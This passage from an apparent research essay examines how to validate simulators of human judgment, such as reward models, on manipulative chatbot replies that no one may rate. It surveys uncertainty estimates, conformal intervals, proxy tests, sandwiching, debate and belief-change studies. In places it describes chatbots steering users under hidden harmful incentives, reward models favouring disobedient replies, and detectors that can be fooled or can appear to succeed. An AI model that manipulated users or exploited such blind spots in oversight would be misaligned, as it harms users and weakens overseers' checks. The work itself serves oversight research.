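In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of uncertainty rises on unfamiliar data. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 comparisons to predict which of two replies people prefer. For each pair of replies, the model estimates an uncertainty of at least 1, which grows as the pair gets further from the training data, and divides its raw prediction by that number. A raw prediction of 1.5 becomes an 82% chance that people prefer one reply over the other if the uncertainty is 1, but a 73% chance if it is 1.5.

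Uncertainty was higher on two benchmarks the model hadn't trained on than on its own training and validation data, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Xu and colleagues then sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and compared this with sending the same number of pairs at random. These are the accuracies on RM-Bench, the harder benchmark:

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
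|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The uncertainty estimate is useful because it picks out pairs where a second opinion helps more than usual, but it misses many errors. RM-Bench's hard subset tests whether a model notices small differences in content despite misleading differences in style. Accuracy on that subset was 44.9% with no pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, 65.3% at the 44.1% setting and 78.9% with every pair sent. Sending the remaining pairs added 13.6 points, so in at least 13.6% of the hard pairs, the original model was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was right, and the uncertainty was too low to trigger a second opinion. These pairs don't involve manipulation, but they resemble manipulation in ordinary prose more closely than the repetitive and off-topic replies in the InfoRM tests do.

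### Estimating accuracy without ratings

A company may care less about individual flags than about the simulator's overall error rate on withheld replies. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a simple way to estimate it called average thresholded confidence. The company would apply it as follows:

1. Calculate the simulator's confidence in each of its predictions for permitted replies.
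2. Choose a threshold so that the share of permitted replies below it equals the known error rate, 5%.
3. Count the withheld replies below the same threshold. If there are 600 out of 2,000, the estimated error rate is 30%.

On image and text datasets from that period, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The approach works when confidence falls as errors become more common. If the simulator were confident about every manipulative reply and wrong about all of them, the estimated error rate would be 0% and the true rate 100%.

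Garg and colleagues prove that every method of this kind has such a weakness. Without an assumption about the classifier or the shift, ratings of the old inputs and the text of the new ones don't determine accuracy on the new inputs. Two common assumptions can give different accuracy estimates from the same data. Suppose the company has ratings for 50 plain and 50 warm replies, and the simulator predicts approval for all of them. Raters approve of 45 plain replies and 30 warm ones, so the simulator is wrong about 25% of the replies. In a new batch of 100 unrated replies, 60 are warm.

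One assumption, *covariate shift*, is that the mix of replies has changed but people would still judge each kind as before. They would then disapprove of 10% of the 40 plain replies and 40% of the 60 warm ones, which gives 4 + 24 = 28 errors.

The other assumption, *label shift*, is that the share of good replies has changed, but good and bad replies look the same as before. In the old batch, 40% of approved replies and 80% of disapproved replies were warm. A new batch that is 60% warm must then be half approved and half disapproved, so the simulator makes 50 errors. The company's data fit 28% and 50% equally well.

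Collecting more unlabelled text doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about methods that output a set of possible labels. Extra unlabelled inputs describe the new inputs more precisely, but when the shift is unrestricted they can't establish how people would label them. Some labelled examples would help a great deal, but getting them for withheld replies means showing those replies to people. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) derive a performance guarantee for a new distribution, with a margin of error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labelled examples from that distribution.

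Another way to estimate accuracy is to train two simulators separately and use the share of inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. This works only if the simulators' mistakes are related in the right way. Garg and colleagues note that methods that rely on a model's confidence being well calibrated on new inputs tend to give poor estimates.

Even without any assumption, however, disagreement between the two simulators sets a minimum for their average error rate. Suppose that, for 200 of the 2,000 withheld replies, they disagree about whether a reader would approve. Exactly one of them must be wrong each time, so they make at least 100 errors each on average, an error rate of 5%. They could also both be wrong about the other 1,800, which would bring the average to 1,900 errors, or 95%. The company can therefore use disagreement to show that its simulators are bad, but not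 to show that they are good.

### Prediction intervals

*Conformal prediction* uses a simulator's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. Suppose the simulator predicts ratings from 1 to 10, and the company collects fresh ratings for 99 permitted replies. It sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 2 points. If the simulator predicts a 7 for a new permitted reply, the interval runs from 5 to 9.

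The interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the actual rating, however bad the simulator is, because the new reply's error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 95 of those places are within the interval. This requires the new reply to be *exchangeable* with the other 99, as it would be if the company had drawn all 100 at random from the same collection. The 95% is an average over all replies, so the intervals for tier 2 could fail much more than 5% of the time.

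*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives less weight during training to replies with wide prediction intervals. The coverage guarantee for these intervals assumes that new replies are exchangeable with the ones people rated. But training changes what the chatbot writes, so its later replies violate this assumption.

Under covariate shift, developers can restore the guarantee by giving the past errors importance weights, like those Ackermann and colleagues gave to comparisons. The new reply also gets a weight, and the calculation treats its error as infinitely large because that error is unknown. If the new reply has more than 5% of the total weight, the 95% interval covers the whole scale.

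Suppose the company wants intervals for tier 2 alone. Ratings from the other tiers get zero weight, and with n tier 2 ratings, the new reply holds 1/(n + 1) of the total weight. The company therefore needs at least 19 tier 2 ratings before it can give a 95% interval narrower than the full scale.

For a withheld tier, n is zero, so the weight is undefined because recalculating it means dividing by zero. The most the company could do is give all the weight to the new reply, which produces a correct but useless interval from 1 to 10.

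Software may still return a narrower interval. Developers often estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If this classifier gives permitted replies a 2% chance of being withheld, their weights become positive, and enough such replies will make the calculated interval finite. The company knows the correct figure is zero because it wrote the rule that separates the two groups. The classifier gives 2% only because it failed to separate them.

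### A harmless poem and a manipulative reply

A distance detector would very likely flag the *Beowulf* poem, because nothing like it appears among the familiar replies. Reward models might disagree about it too, if some penalise strange formats and others respond to the correct steps. These warnings would all be false alarms. The poem is harmless, so the company can easily resolve them by showing it to raters.

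The reply about family photos is harder to detect. If its representation resembles those of friendly permitted replies, its distance from them is small and its Bayesian uncertainty is low. Ensemble members trained on the same ratings probably all rate it favorably. Average thresholded confidence then counts the prediction as correct, and a conformal interval based on permitted replies is narrow and wrong.

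A detector could still flag the family-photos reply. The needlessly cautious replies that InfoRM flagged were fluent and polite, so its representation can capture more than strange wording. A representation that separated pressure from advice would put the family-photos reply far from honest ones, even if the reply's wording were ordinary.

InfoRM's internal representation may distinguish manipulative replies from honest ones, depending on the ratings used to train it. Training keeps information that helps predict raters' preferences and discards the rest. If raters noticed pressure in milder replies and marked it down, training favors keeping information about pressure. Otherwise, it tends to discard the difference between an honest reply and a manipulative one, because that difference doesn't help predict the ratings.

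Penalising flagged replies during training can also make a detector look better than it is. As with human review, the manipulative replies that remain are the ones the detector misses, so the share of replies flagged falls and the company appears to have succeeded.

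## Proxy validation sets: safe tests that stand in for the withheld ones

A shift detector produces no human ratings. To get some, the company could ask people to rate replies that resemble the withheld ones but are safe to show, then compare those ratings with the simulator's. A *proxy validation set* consists of inputs or raters that a developer can use safely and whose results it treats as evidence about withheld inputs. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the FRAME programme, which gives participants proxy scenarios to limit the risk to them. Gao and colleagues also used a proxy, a gold reward model that took the place of human raters.

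### What a proxy can replace

The company could build a proxy for the reply that exploits a user's fear of losing family photos to keep them subscribed. It could change the reply's severity or topic, who judges it, or what the judges have to do.

A milder version keeps the content but reduces the pressure. For example, the reply might say once, in passing, that the user's photos "will miss them". Tier 2 is this kind of proxy for the withheld tiers. Such a proxy is misleading if people respond differently to strong and weak pressure, for example by marking down clumsy pressure but approving of pressure they don't notice.

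A trivial version keeps the technique at full strength but aims it at a belief that hardly matters. For example, the chatbot might hint that quitting a game will delete a high score the player set ten minutes ago. Believing this until the end of the study does little harm. But people care less about a high score than about a family photo, and the technique may not work without something they care about. The trivial version could also overstate the technique's effect, because people have little reason to defend a belief they have only just formed. Simulators may also do worse on subjects that matter to people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which language models' success at reproducing the main effects of human experiments fell from 77% to 42% on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

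The company can also weaken the raters, and might do so by giving them one minute to judge a harmless but misleading reply about refund deadlines. Other people, with an hour and the full terms of service, establish the right answer. The time limit stands in for a chatbot skilled enough to mislead an unhurried reader. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests a similar stand-in for human limits, which is to show the judge only part of what an AI agent did. These tests mislead if the raters fail for a different reason than people would on the withheld inputs. A hurried rater goes wrong because they lack a fact, while a frightened reader may overlook a fact that is on the screen.

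Harmless component tasks can measure parts of the reply's effect separately. One group of raters says whether a key sentence implies that cancelling deletes photos, and whether cancelling really does delete them. Another group says how much losing the photos would worry them. Suppose 20% don't realise that the implication is false and 30% would be very worried. If the reply works only on people who are in both groups, it works on 6% of readers if the two traits are independent, but it could work on anywhere from none to 20% if they aren't. Worry may also stop people from checking whether the implication is true, in which case even 20% is too low. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing AI oversight methods that divide a hard judgment into easier ones face the same difficulty, because they have no good way to recombine uncertain, correlated parts.

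Component tasks can also measure the wrong skill. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but no better at telling true from false unless the training came with a prompt to think about accuracy. A simulator could therefore predict perfectly who identifies a manipulation tactic and still be wrong about who is deceived by it.

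Participants in any of these tests may also be on their guard. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.83 points and made them argue back more. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar warning made no detectable difference when a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, though the estimate was uncertain by about four points either way. Warnings may matter less when the persuader relies on evidence. They also matter less if the company wants considered judgments, because a warned rater is already partly informed.

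### The argument from a proxy to withheld replies

A company that relies on a proxy reasons roughly as follows:

1. The simulator accurately predicts people's responses to the proxy.
2. The mechanism that drives those responses also drives people's responses to withheld replies.
3. Therefore, the simulator accurately predicts people's responses to withheld replies.

Ordinary validation can establish premise 1, that the simulator is accurate on the proxy set. The argument depends mainly on premise 2, that this accuracy carries over to the withheld replies. Suppose readers approve of permitted replies that give them good reasons, and of withheld replies that frighten them. A simulator that responds only to good reasons could predict approval perfectly on the proxy set and still be useless on the withheld replies.

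Even if premise 2 is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Fear might drive people's responses in both cases, while the simulator does well on the proxy through a shortcut, such as giving high scores to replies that mention family. The argument also requires that the simulator be accurate because it tracks the mechanism.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a similar argument for training AI agents on easy tasks in the hope that they will do well on hard ones. The argument assumes that success on the easy task reliably indicates success on the hard one, and that both this link and the agent's performance carry over from training to real use. Nobody can directly measure how well performance carries over without evaluating the hard task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict what will carry over or get better at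 evaluating the hard task itself. The company cannot take the second approach as long as nobody judges its withheld replies.

Social scientists use the same argument when they compare a language model with people in one setting and then let the model replace people in a related one. Hullman and colleagues discuss proposals to extend this to studies that researchers can't run on people, such as riskier versions of the Stanford Prison experiment. They conclude that a good match in the first setting can't guarantee one in the second. The model's training data may, for example, include the published results of the first study. Of 53 comparisons in one review, only one tested the model against people on new scenarios. A company that builds its proxy from well-known persuasion experiments would have the same problem, so it should write new material.

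Hullman and colleagues describe one way to get a valid estimate even if the model has memorised some answers. Researchers define a finite set of scenarios, draw some at random and collect human responses to those. This method again requires coverage.

To support premise 2, researchers can remove one ingredient of a message at a time and see when the message's effect changes. *Just the Facts* did this with a chatbot's conversations about conspiracy theories. Cutting the chatbot's writing from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation made no credible difference. The effect clearly weakened only when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, so facts were a key part of the mechanism.

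The company could run the same experiment on permitted replies by removing the warmth, the fear or the useful advice and checking whether the simulator's predictions change as much as people's ratings do. Premise 2 becomes more plausible for the next tier if the same ingredients matter equally in tiers 0, 1 and 2, and less plausible if fear starts to matter only in tier 2. The result of *Just the Facts* is also a reason for caution in using ordinary AI persuasion as a proxy for manipulation. A developer can learn little about messages that bypass the reader's reasoning by studying an effect that depends on facts.

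Even if people judge familiar and new replies by the same mechanism, that doesn't help a simulator whose training ratings are too remote from the new replies. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on several datasets and tested them all on another. Two of the training datasets produced reasonably large gaps between the scores of better and worse replies, but their comparisons had few links to the test comparisons. Models trained on these two did worse than a model trained on a better-connected dataset. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so this result concerns agreement between models.

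### Holding out a tier

The company can test its extrapolation on tier 2, where it already knows the simulator's error rate. It treats tier 2 as withheld, predicts the error rate there from tiers 0 and 1, and compares the prediction with the observed rate. The error rate rises from 3% in tier 0 to 8% in tier 1, so a straight line predicts 13% for tier 2. Multiplying by the same factor at each step predicts 21%. The observed rate is 15%, so the straight line is more accurate here.

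In practice, the company would have to estimate the error rates from real data, and it would need about 1,200 ratings in tier 2 to get the 95% margin of error down to two points. With 80 ratings, the margin is about eight points, too wide to distinguish 13% from 15%.

The three known error rates can then be extended to the withheld tiers in several ways:

| What happens after tier 2 | Error in tier 3 | Error in tier 4 |
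|---|---|---|
| Errors follow the best straight line through tiers 0, 1 and 2 | 21% | 27% |
| Errors follow the straight line through tiers 1 and 2 | 22% | 29% |
| Each rise is two points larger than the last | 24% | 35% |
| Readers stop noticing the pressure and start to approve | 90% | 90% |

The smooth rules predict nearly the same error rate for tier 3 but differ more beyond it. If all 2,000 withheld replies were in tier 3 and the error rate there were 24%, the simulator would be wrong on 480 of them, and its total error rate would be 5.4%. If readers stopped noticing the pressure and the error rate were 90% (an invented figure), it would be wrong on 1,800, and the total would be 6.7%. The worst-case range was 4.9% to 6.9%, so a smooth rule would narrow it a lot. But error rates of 3%, 8% and 15% are equally compatible with an abrupt change at tier 3, and a successful prediction for tier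 2 doesn't rule one out.

There is some reason to expect abrupt changes. According to *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, people resist persuasion when they recognise that their position is vulnerable, and it may take a threshold level of recognition to trigger resistance, with more recognition not necessarily producing more resistance. If severe manipulation is severe partly because readers don't recognise it, their resistance could vanish from one tier to the next. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another part of the same research agenda, calls for experiments on how small changes affect oversight methods that involve people, and lists this among the questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work. Dividing the permitted tiers more finely might reveal an early change in the trend of the errors, but only if that change starts before tier 3.

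A fair rehearsal must also leave tier 2 out of the simulator's training data, since the company can't train on withheld tiers either. Suppose a simulator trained only on tiers 0 and 1 is wrong on 21% of tier 2 replies, eight points more than the 13% predicted by the straight line. The line through tiers 1 and 2 predicts an error rate of 22% in tier 3. If that prediction were also eight points too low, the actual rate would be about 30%.

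### Proxies that expose shortcuts

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 tests of how reward models perform on unfamiliar material, and compared the tests to wind-tunnel tests of aircraft parts. In each test, a reward model learns from one kind of instruction and then picks the better of two replies to another kind.

In many of the tests, the new material was simply very different from the training material or much harder, and the main model, LLaMA-30B, did well. It reached 84% on questions about US history after training on Python programming, and 75% on much harder Raven matrices, a type of visual puzzle, after training on easy ones.

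Other tests separated following instructions from habits that usually go with it. In a simplified example, the prompt is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, and it includes a remark that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often scored the disobedient reply higher. Across all the tests, LLaMA-30B chose the correct reply on 66% of examples, but its choices matched those of a simple rule on 70%. That rule picks the reply that a language model rates as more like ordinary text. On average, larger models did better on the tests that were merely unfamiliar, but not on those designed to expose such habits.

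Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest tests into a benchmark called GENIES. On six of them, even the best of the training methods they compared did no better than chance, or barely better. A common way of fine-tuning reached 94% on familiar data but improved on an untrained model by only 4% on the new data. The best method reached 86% on familiar data but improved by 12% on the new data, out of a possible 48% or so. Choosing a simulator by its accuracy on permitted replies could therefore mean choosing one that does worse on withheld inputs.

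The company should look for proxies where a shortcut and the real mechanism predict different ratings. For example, it could pair a cold reply that gives the right steps for cancelling with a warm one that leaves out a step, and tell raters about the omission. A simulator that relies on warmth would wrongly prefer the warm reply, though this method catches only the shortcuts the company has thought of.

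Later studies still find that accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used six existing preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The study trained a small reward model on one dataset, used it to label further examples, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on those labels. Researchers use this setup, called weak-to-strong training, to imitate people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The study then tested both models on the other datasets in the same category, which differed in their prompts, writing style and instructions to raters.

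In one case, the larger model beat the small one by 1.48 points on the familiar set but by only 0.52 on another. Le and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by keeping the larger model's internal representations close to their original values. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Yet one model trained this way gained 0.33 points on its own set and fell 2.61 points below the small model on another. These sets all aim to measure the same broad quality in ordinary text, and the step from tier 2 to severe manipulation is probably bigger than the differences between them.

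*Trust Functions* (2026) is more encouraging. Its method learns which of the weak model's labels to trust, and training on those matched and sometimes beat training on correct labels. The tests covered world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, where researchers can check the answers. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark with 1,097 cases, is closer to the company's problem because it tests whether reward models adjust their scores when users want different things.

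### From easy problems to hard ones

Researchers have also studied whether models trained on easy problems can solve hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two hopeful results from 2024. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard problems. Sun and colleagues found that reward models could generalize from easy problems to hard ones even where the models that produced answers did not.

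Kordi and colleagues suspected that these studies relied too much on people's ideas of what is difficult. They instead measured difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. Their method comes from educational testing and amounts to the Bradley–Terry formula with the problem as the opponent, so the chance that a model solves a problem depends on how far the model's ability exceeds the problem's difficulty. Kordi and colleagues then divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

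Training helped most on groups similar in difficulty to the training group. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and some models ended up worse than before training. On one set of exam-style questions, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the next-easiest groups, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. If simulators of human judgment behave similarly, success one tier beyond the training data is weak evidence of success three tiers beyond it.

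Human measures of difficulty hardly matched difficulty for the models. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for the models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. The company's tiers reflect people's views of severity, so they may not rank replies by difficulty for a simulator. The errors of 3%, 8% and 15% happen to rise with severity, but the error on the next tier may not fit that pattern.

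*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on hard problems also did well on easy ones, while Kordi and colleagues found little benefit in either direction, from hard to easy or from easy to hard. Transfer from hard to easy wouldn't help the company, which has ratings only for the milder replies.

Transfer between kinds of task can be lopsided too. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), chatbots trained with a reward model on open-ended conversations did nearly as well at mathematics as chatbots trained specifically on it. Training with an automatic answer-checker improved open-ended replies only up to a point, whatever the prompts. The paper studied chatbots rather than simulators, but the result suggests caution about proxies chosen mainly because their answers are easy to check.

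### Experiments with weaker raters

*Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests oversight on a task where an AI is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and the experts judge the results at the end. The ordinary people stand in for those who will have to supervise AI systems that know more than anyone.

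In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and 100 without it. One group answered exam questions. The other answered questions about stories that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with five minutes for each question. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

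| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

These averages come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group because that person, working alone, was not weaker than the chatbot (scoring 84% in one group and 89% in the other). Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which people supervising a more capable AI could not. Even so, when the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of those exam questions and 12% of those reading questions.

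Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps the three roles and measures an oversight method by the gap between non-experts' and experts' results. The company could test whether its simulator predicts that gap. Hurried raters would react to a misleading but harmless reply, and people with time and expert help would judge it carefully. If the simulator predicted the same verdict for both groups, it would probably miss manipulation too.

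The company could also vary the time limit to create tiers of raters. If the simulator's errors grew smoothly as the limit fell from ten minutes to three, the company could predict the error at one minute and check the prediction. Wen and colleagues did not vary evaluators' abilities in their experiment, but they recommend similar work that does.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true and false claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for an assigned side, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

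The results for AI judges matter more to a company validating a simulator. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. In most settings, weaker AI judges did not improve comparably to people, so it is doubtful that a weak model can stand in for a person with little knowledge.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tried to make AI judges more human by giving them people's demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. A simulator should share people's mistakes, so this higher accuracy is a flaw in a simulator, even though it is useful in a judge. If both groups judged the same claims, their verdicts must have differed on at least 8.4% of them.

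### Weakened doses of manipulation

Psychologists who study *inoculation* already have weakened examples of manipulation. William McGuire proposed in 1961 that exposure to weak arguments against a belief could help people resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine made from a weakened virus protects against the full-strength one. Researchers have since used the method widely against misinformation. In the online game *Bad News*, players take the role of someone who spreads it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos containing weakened examples of emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating.

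Inoculation seems to work. *AI Watchdog* cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation helps people judge what to believe without making them distrust everything. An earlier 2010 meta-analysis found that the resistance extends to arguments the treatment didn't include. This slightly supports premise 2, because it suggests that people respond to different attacks in partly the same way.

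The most useful material for the company targets techniques rather than particular false claims. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, lists logical fallacies, emotional manipulation and conspiratorial reasoning among these techniques. The company could adapt a weakened example of each to subscriptions and write several versions of increasing strength within the permitted tiers. It could then hold out a technique as well as a tier, by training the simulator on emotional language and scapegoating, then testing it on false dichotomies.

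But a weakened dose, as *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* explains, consists of a warning that the person's belief will be attacked and a refutation of the attack in advance, which makes it different from a mild version of a manipulative message. Published responses to such doses therefore come from people who were on their guard, and they could make a simulator underestimate how well the same technique works on people who aren't.

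Inoculation doses are also too weak to test a simulator well. According to *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19*, researchers weaken the challenge until it no longer changes the person's position but still triggers a defence. A simulator could therefore predict every response to a successful dose by assuming that people always resist. The company would have to remove the warnings and refutations, strengthen some of the messages until they sometimes succeed, and collect new ratings. *AI Watchdog* adds that most of the evidence comes from static media, so it is unclear how well inoculation works in a conversation that mixes helpful and manipulative turns. To learn about chatbot replies, the company would also need to test its new material in conversations.

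## How predicted belief change compares with that of real people

Several studies have compared simulators' predictions of belief change with the changes people reported. Participants saw all the material in these studies, so the comparisons cover only permitted inputs. They still matter to the company, because there is little reason to trust a simulator on a severely manipulative message if it mispredicts the effect of an ordinary one.

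### Conversations with a hidden incentive

In the experiment behind *The Hidden Puppet Master* (March 2026), 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o, such as whether mental health apps help people. Before and after the conversation, they rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices.

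In four conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive, either harmful or prosocial, and its messages were either tailored to the participant's profile or generic. At each turn it could use one of three randomly drawn tactics, such as frightening the user or citing an authority. In the two control conditions, it gave balanced advice, either tailored or generic. Participants who faced a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief.

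The researchers then tested four language models as simulators. Each model received the statement, the participant's initial rating and the full conversation, and predicted the final rating. The last row of this table adds a trivial rule for comparison, which predicts that nobody's rating changes:

| Simulator | Correlation with actual changes | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
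| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.3 |
| "No change" | none | 15.8 | about 22 |

The trivial rule, which predicts no change, has an average error of 15.8 points because that is how far ratings moved on average. Only GPT-4o clearly beat it, by 1.5 points, and Llama did worse than the rule. All four models predicted to some extent who would move and in which direction, but even a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's changes (0.46² = 0.21). No simulator could reach a correlation of 1, since people vary for reasons that aren't in the transcript. The highest achievable correlation is hard to estimate because researchers can't repeat a first conversation with the same person to see how much the result varies.

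Llama's correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4o's, so much of its extra error comes from the scale of its predictions. If a developer rescaled them to fit the human data, the root-mean-square error would fall to about 22 × √(1 − 0.44²), or 20 points. The developer could do this for permitted replies, but it has no human data for withheld replies and would have to assume that the same correction applies to them.

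GPT-4o's predicted final ratings were 1.3 points too low on average, while Gemini's were 2.1 points too high and Llama's were 2.8 points too high. *The Hidden Puppet Master* interprets GPT-4o's bias as a tendency to treat people's beliefs as more stable than they are. That doesn't quite follow, because the errors are in predicted agreement with the statement, not predicted movement toward the chatbot's goal. When the chatbot steered people away from the statement, a prediction that was too low overestimated its influence.

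Only Llama's accuracy clearly depended on the condition. It made larger errors when the incentive was harmful, because it predicted too much belief change. GPT-4o had its highest correlation, 0.54, for tailored conversations with a harmful incentive. All four models had their lowest correlations, from 0.18 to 0.34, for tailored conversations with a prosocial incentive. The researchers suggest that overt persuasion is easier to predict. If they are right, a simulator's accuracy on overt manipulation is weak evidence of its accuracy on subtle manipulation.

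Adding the participants' demographics, personality scores and values made little difference. It raised DeepSeek's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 and left the other models' almost unchanged. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study that found a similar weakness in "digital twins", which are simulators built to copy particular people. They failed to reproduce those people's views.

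These tests were easier than the company's task in one respect, because the models could read the participant's side of the conversation. Someone who writes "I hadn't thought of that, you're right" has partly revealed their final rating. A withheld reply has no such transcript because nobody has answered it. The researchers also avoided extreme or high-stakes harms, and they caution that their data may underestimate how far manipulation moves people in more serious cases. The predictions therefore cover the same mild conversations that people had and don't extrapolate to stronger ones.

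All four simulators are well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better. Results of this kind can change greatly with the model used. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the effects in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07 with the actual effects, while GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.89, about the same as the 0.87 of 119 human experts.

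### Detecting manipulation and predicting its effect

*The Hidden Puppet Master* also tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation and deception track belief change. GPT-4o applied the methods' instructions to all 1,035 conversations, producing nine scores for each. Eight scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with how far the participant's rating moved. The ninth, a 1-to-5 score for overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14, which is still very weak.

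The company sorted its replies into tiers by how strongly they manipulate the reader. If the sorters looked for manipulative tactics, tier 2 replies may not change beliefs more than tier 1 replies do, because a message can contain an obvious guilt trip that nobody falls for, and a subtle message can change beliefs without any recognisable tactic. A simulator trained to recognise the tiers could then be useless for predicting belief change.

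### A simulated person with linked beliefs

Moore and colleagues used newer models in their June 2026 study and tried to improve the simulator's design as well. Their simulated target's network of linked beliefs is a Bayesian network, which stores the probability of each belief given the beliefs that influence it. They built one for each of 27 debate propositions and used it as follows:

1. A language model proposes four beliefs that could explain why people accept or reject the proposition, and draws arrows from each belief to whatever it influences.
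2. Another language model estimates how likely a randomly chosen American adult is to hold each combination of these beliefs.
3. Software turns the estimates into conditional probabilities and removes links that have no clear effect. About 3.5 beliefs per proposition remain.
4. The target receives a starting belief in the proposition and a personality that responds to logic, emotion or authority.
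5. After each message from the persuader, GPT-5.4 mini splits it into at most five claims and notes the direction and style of each. The fixed rule then updates the probabilities, and GPT-5.4 mini writes the target's reply.

The rule multiplies the odds of a belief by

1 + (force × relevance / 3) × direction

for a claim that supports it. Force is how strongly the claim's style works on this target, relevance runs from 0 to 1, and direction reaches 1 for a claim wholly in favour. For an opposing claim, the rule divides the odds by the corresponding amount.

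Suppose the proposition is that social media are making people stupid, and the target assigns a 50% probability to the belief that short-form feeds reduce attention span. The persuader makes a claim wholly in favour of that belief, with a force of 1 and a relevance of 0.9. The multiplier is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so the odds go from 1 to 1.3 and the probability rises to 56.5%. If the proposition has a 66% probability when the belief is true and 34% when it is false, its own probability rises from 50% to 0.565 × 66% + 0.435 × 34%, or about 52%. This claim moves the target by about two points, and a four-turn dialogue can contain up to 20 such claims.

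None of the first three steps measures how arguments change people's minds. The network starts from language models' estimates of what people believe, so its accuracy needs to be tested against human dialogues.

### How the network compared with people

Moore and colleagues compared the network with a plain language model playing a person, and with a language model that received a description of the network but no update rule. This table puts their results on a 100-point scale where possible:

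| Test | People | Network | Plain model | Model with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness, according to GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| Replay error | 15.1 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | not measured | 7.7 | 15.4 | 23.6 |
| Extra movement when the persuader only restates the claim | not measured | −6.9 | +7.6 | +9.8 |
| Rank of the restating persuader among six | not measured | 6th | 2nd | 1st |

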